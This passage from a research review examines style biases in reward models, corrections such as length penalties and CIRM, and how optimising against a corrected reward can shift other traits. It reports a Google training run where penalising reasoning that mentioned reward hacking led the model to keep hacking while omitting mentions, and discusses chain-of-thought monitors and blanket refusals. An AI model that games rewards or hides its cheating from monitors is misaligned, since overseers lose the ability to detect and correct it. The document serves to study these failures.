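The pattern is similar to the one in the simple model. Local regression nearly removed GRM's dependence on style, but GRM's score fell by 17 points on Easy and by only about one on Normal. On FsfairX, local regression overcorrected, and the reward model began to score plain answers higher than styled ones. CIRM avoided this trade-off mainly by leaving the bias in place. It narrowed the gap between Easy and Hard by 2.4 points on GRM and widened it slightly on FsfairX, where it edited fewer than 0.1% of the neurons.

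The right amount of correction also depends on the benchmark. Local regression overcorrected on another benchmark but undercorrected on RewardBench. There it raised FsfairX's overall accuracy from 86.7% to 90.1%, but the model remained more accurate when the better reply was longer (93.5%) than when it was shorter (86.0%).

DynaCF is the main exception to the trade-off, since it gained on Hard and lost almost nothing on Easy. In the simple model, this can happen only if the reward model also gets better at judging content. DynaCF's gain on Normal fits that explanation.

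Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often style misleads. Suppose that the better reply has the more attractive style in a share q of the pairs that a reward model has to judge, and the less attractive style in the rest. With the accuracies from *Patterning in Practice*, the change in overall accuracy is

−14.0q + 14.2(1 − q)

The original and repaired models are equally accurate when q, the share of pairs in which the better reply is also the more attractive one, is about 0.5. When q is 58%, the repaired model is about 2 points less accurate, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy on ordinary preference data would reject the repair. But training a language model against the reward changes q. It favours replies that score well, including poor ones that score well because of their style, so pairs like those in the Hard split matter more than you would expect from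 their frequency in the original data.

### Beyond fixed pairs

Most of the evidence so far comes from pairs of replies written before the repair, but some of the studies also use the repaired reward model to choose among a language model's replies. Fein and colleagues had the edited models pick the best of 64 answers to school mathematics problems. Among answers to the same question, the absolute value of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.076 to 0.007. The share of chosen answers that were correct rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%, so length had not been causing many of the mistakes.

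Other tests use the reward model to label pairs and then train a language model on the labels, a method called direct preference optimisation. The CIRM researchers did this with Llama 3 8B and had GPT-4 Turbo compare the results with its own answers:

| Source of labels | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| GRM | 47.5% | 37.5% |
| GRM with length penalty | 40.2% | 44.5% |
| GRM with CIRM | 50.1% | 41.9% |

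The length penalty came last on one measure and first on the other, so the best repair depends on how one corrects for the judge's bias toward length. This kind of training also puts limited pressure on the reward model, which scores an existing set of replies once and never scores the trained model's new replies.

The CausalRM study goes furthest, training language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps writing new replies and the reward model keeps scoring them. It used mathematics problems with known answers, so measuring the result didn't require a judge. It also included InfoRM, an earlier repair that has an information bottleneck but doesn't split the activations into two lists.

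| Reward model | Accuracy on fixed pairs | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 67.8% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% |

Before this training, the language model answered 66.9% of the problems correctly. CausalRM therefore kept its advantage after reinforcement learning, at least in mathematics. InfoRM was less than 2 points behind the ordinary reward model on fixed pairs, but the language model trained with InfoRM finished almost 20 points behind the one trained with the ordinary reward model, and did worse than before training. The reward InfoRM predicted kept rising while the language model's answers got worse.

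## What happens when a model is trained against the corrected score

Testing on fixed pairs of replies can miss a fault like InfoRM's because, during training, the reward model scores whatever the language model currently writes, and each update makes high-scoring replies more common.

### How training enlarges a small bias

Under the usual objective, the best model gives each reply a probability proportional to π_ref · exp(r / β). Here π_ref is the starting model's probability for that reply, r is the reply's reward, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

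Suppose the starting model gives a correct but hedged answer to some question 90% of the time and a confident wrong answer 10% of the time. The reward model scores the wrong answer 0.3 higher. On the Bradley–Terry formula it would choose the wrong answer 57% of the time, which is close to a tie. Training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer, which start at 1 to 9, by exp(0.3/β):

| β | Odds multiplied by | Confident wrong answers after training |
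|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 69% |
| 0.05 | 403 | 98% |

A higher β limits the damage, but it also limits what the model can learn from the parts of the reward that are right.

Benchmark accuracy measures only which reply scored higher, but Lamparth and colleagues point out that training also depends on how much higher. Doubling every reward leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving β, which in this example would turn 69% into 98%. Subtracting a style bias usually changes the overall scale of the rewards too, so a corrected reward model can train a different language model even when it ranks every test pair as before.

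### What a correction can do

Developers usually estimate a bias on the audit distribution, their fixed set of test replies. In the simplest case, they fit the reward as a weighted sum of measured features, such as length and confidence, and subtract the part due to length:

corrected reward = r − g · length

Here g is the fitted weight on length. On the same replies, the correction leaves the weights of the other features unchanged, so it seems to have affected only length. Its effect can be different on replies the trained model writes.

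Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by comparing two trained models, one trained on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. They look at whether the true reward (the real quality of the replies) went up or down, and whether the average of any other spurious feature moved:

| True reward | Other spurious features stay put | Another spurious feature moves |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
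| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Success with a side effect is the easiest outcome to mistake for a clean success, because the replies really have improved. A developer who checks only their quality would miss other changes, such as the model becoming more flattering.

Overcorrection may occur because the developer subtracted too much from the score, in which case a weaker correction would help. Or it may occur because length carried real information about quality, in which case rescaling the correction generally won't recover the lost information. Training several models with corrections of different strengths can help distinguish these cases.

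The outcome can also depend on which replies the developer used to estimate the bias. A correction based on human labels may succeed where one based on an LLM judge's labels fails, even with the same reward model and starting model.

### Why a fixed test set can't tell the outcomes apart

Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same correction can lead to success, success with a side effect, substitution or overcorrection, depending on the starting model. The reward model, the test replies, the true reward and β are identical in all four cases, so any score computed from the test replies is identical too, even if the tester knows the true quality of every reply.

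The proof uses an artificial world in which a reply is just three numbers, for its length, confidence and quality. The true reward is w · quality, and the reward model adds a bonus for each style feature:

r = a · length + b · confidence + w · quality

The correction removes the first term. In the starting model's replies, the three numbers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and confidence is uncorrelated with quality. For a reward of this form, training shifts the averages and leaves the correlations alone. A bonus for length raises average length, and it also shifts every feature that is correlated with length in the starting model's replies. Removing the bonus undoes those shifts:

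change in average confidence = −a · corr(length, confidence) / β

change in true reward = −a · w · corr(length, quality) / β

With a, w and β all set to 1, four starting models could give these results:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | Success with a side effect |
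| −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

In the second and third rows, the starting model's longer replies tend to be less confident, so the length bonus had kept confidence down and removing it lets confidence rise. A standard benchmark can't reveal this, because the effect depends on correlations in the starting model's own writing and the benchmark's replies come from other sources. The theorem covers ranking accuracy, win rates on fixed replies and style-controlled accuracy, so it applies to RM-Bench and to the headline score of RewardBench 2.

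The theorem shows that the four cases can occur, but not how often. Benchmark scores may still predict training results fairly well on average, as Liu, Yao and colleagues found for RM-Bench. But Lamparth and colleagues cite a case in which the reward model with the highest score on the original RewardBench produced the weakest language model when used for training.

In the artificial world, testing on the starting model's own replies would reveal both correlations and let the tester predict the outcome. The test is less reliable with real models, because a kind of reply that was too rare to appear in the sample can become common after strong training.

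### What a sufficient test has to measure

A second theorem shows that a tester can always identify the outcome if they have replies from both trained models, know their true reward and track every spurious feature. The proof is short because those measurements define the outcomes. The theorem is useful in practice because it specifies what a study has to report.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a correction should:

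- use the corrected reward model to train a language model briefly, or to pick the best of several replies
- repeat this with at least two starting models from different families
- report the change in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as in correctness
- report how much the correction changed the scale of the rewards

These tests are also limited because the true reward is usually unavailable, which is why developers need a reward model. Studies therefore have to use a substitute, such as accuracy on questions with known answers. An average can also stay the same while individual replies change, for example if a model becomes more confident about history and less confident about medicine.

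Picking the best of several replies is also a much weaker test than training. Choosing the best of 64 can make any given reply at most 64 times as likely. With β at 0.1, full training multiplies the odds of a reply by about 22,000 for each extra point of reward. A bias that looks harmless in best-of-64 selection could still dominate after training.

### The length-penalty experiment

To see whether substitution happens in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, against Skywork-Llama 8B, one of the reward models that Fein and colleagues had studied. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several replies to the same prompt, for 600 steps with β at 0.02. The reward was

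reward = r − λ · tokens / 100

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four models at each setting, with different random seeds. At the middle setting, every 100 tokens cost a reply 4 points. As the penalty rose, the results changed as follows:

| Measure | Change as the penalty rose |
|---|---|
| Average length of replies | 204 → 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 → 0.84 |
| How well stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC) | 0.72 → 0.65 |
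| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 56% → 41% |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | No change |
| How often the model gave in to the user | No significant change |

Replies became shorter, as intended, but the model answered fewer open-ended questions correctly and stated more confidence. A well-calibrated model would have become less confident as its accuracy fell. Confidence and accuracy did not change in the runs without a penalty, so the penalty caused the change, rather than ordinary training on this reward model. Testing only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have made the correction look successful.

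The cause is less certain because stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while trivia accuracy fell by 15 points. Training may have pushed the model towards confidence, which would fit the finding that Skywork-Llama 8B strongly favours unhedged answers. But hedges also take up tokens, so a length penalty would discourage them even if the reward model didn't favour confidence. Accuracy may have fallen because the model had less room to work out an answer before giving it. Repeating the runs with a reward model that doesn't favour confidence would help to separate these explanations.

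Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework meant for questions of this kind. It provides a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common.

The penalty was also crude, because Lamparth and colleagues chose the values of λ in advance instead of estimating how much the reward model favoured length. Fein and colleagues had found that this same reward model penalised padding on school mathematics, so the penalty may partly have corrected a bias the model didn't have. The experiment is therefore better evidence about simple length penalties, which are easy to add and in use by developers, than about corrections fitted to a measured bias.

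Other features could change in the same way. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies by eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Replies that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for model and prompt. The length penalty did not measurably increase sycophancy in the training experiment, although this correlation gave reason to expect it. The result suggests that a correlation between two features is not enough to predict how penalising one will affect the other.

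### Published corrections under selection

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two published length corrections, the probe-based edit by Fein and colleagues and a form of local regression, on five reward models. They used each corrected model to pick the best of several replies.

Local regression worked very well by the usual statistic. Across replies to all the prompts in AlpacaEval, the average size of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But training compares replies to the same prompt, and the correction often failed in those comparisons. After the correction, the four newer reward models favoured shorter replies to a given AlpacaEval prompt, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. On school mathematics, all five models favoured longer replies after the correction, and in the four newer ones the correlation was larger than before.

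Suppose, for example, that hard questions draw replies of about 300 tokens with rewards of about 2, and easy questions draw replies of about 100 tokens with rewards of about 0. Among replies to the same question, length makes no difference to the reward. Across all replies, reward rises by about 1 point per 100 tokens. Subtracting that slope brings the overall correlation close to zero, but it also penalizes longer replies to the same question by 1 point per 100 tokens. The difference between hard and easy questions had no effect on training, because adding the same amount to the reward of every reply to a prompt leaves the optimal model unchanged.

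The effects on quality were mixed. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval fell in two cases and rose in two others, and accuracy on school mathematics fell by 3.6 points in one case. The edit by Fein and colleagues still improved results on four of the five reward models. Lamparth and Fein led the work on both that edit and the new paper, so the failure they reported on the fifth model was of their own method.

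They then surveyed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning:

| What the evidence shows | Number of works |
|---|---|
| True reward fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| True reward rose after training, but the work didn't report the other features needed | 12 |
| No measurement of the change in true reward after training | 13 |

Two of the five works in the first row are there because of the new tests, not because their original results were bad. None of the 30 works reported enough to establish a clean success, and none measured how confident the trained model had become. This missing evidence doesn't show that they failed. The 12 works in the second row reported better replies, which would be good enough for many purposes even with a slight change in tone.

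CausalRM's gains in mathematics, which survived reinforcement learning, are more encouraging, but they don't rule out changes in confidence or sycophancy elsewhere.

### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a related problem in which the text was evidence of what the model was doing. In its example, a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning during a training run. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task as intended, for instance by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem.

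Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), gives detailed figures from a small run that was not part of any production model. Over the course of training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

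The 61% figure would have been badly misleading on its own. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, as the features associated with hacking did, then hacks that the model mentioned fell by only about a tenth, while those it didn't mention roughly quadrupled. The estimate is rough because those features are only a sign of hacking, but the model's vocabulary clearly changed much more than its behaviour improved.

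In this run, as in the length-penalty experiment, training reduced the penalized feature, and the result looked like progress on that measure. To discover the problem, the developers had to examine factual accuracy in one case and the solutions themselves in the other.

Length is at most a rough sign of quality, so a developer might reasonably want to remove its influence. In the length experiment, the pressure may have moved from one style feature to another. A model's statement that it is about to cheat, however, is direct evidence of cheating that a monitor needs. In Google's run, penalising such statements taught the model to leave them out while the hacks could still earn reward, so the cheating continued and became harder to see. Google cites the case as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

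### Using a classifier to measure and to train

A classifier that measures well can thus become less useful once it is used in training. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, reported that GPT-4o could detect reward hacking by reading the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, as it worked on programming tasks. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs. Adding such a monitor to the training reward produced more capable and better-behaved agents, as long as the optimisation was light. Google's run is an example of what can go wrong when training puts pressure on the text that a monitor reads.

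How much this matters depends on how developers use the classifier:

| Use | Pressure on the classifier |
|---|---|
| Filtering replies or flagging them for review | None from training, although users may search for wording that gets through |
| Publishing a safety score | Slight, if developers keep the version that scores best |
| Picking the best of N replies | Limited, since no reply becomes more than N times as likely |
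| Supplying the reward in reinforcement learning | Strong, and growing as β falls or training continues |

The training-pressure view has little relevance to the first use. If tone-only changes reverse 2% of a guard model's correct verdicts and nothing trains the monitored model to exploit this, the figure should stay near 2% while the traffic stays similar. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply either, because it concerns a model optimised against the corrected score. Most of the safety judges and guards discussed earlier are used this way, so a flip rate on realistic text is a sensible measure for them.

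But a filter can become a training signal without anyone intending it. If a company discards the transcripts that its guard flags and trains its next model on the rest, that model also learns from harmful replies that the guard missed because of their style. The effect of one round may be small, but it can build up over several. A gradual drift towards replies that merely sound safe would be harder to notice than the blanket refusals of the model that the Qwen Team trained on its guard's verdict alone.

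Training a model against one reward model can also inflate its scores from a separate LLM judge. If the reward model and the judge both favour confident answers, training against the reward model will raise the judge's scores too. Judges from different companies share many of their errors, so evaluating with a separate classifier reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.
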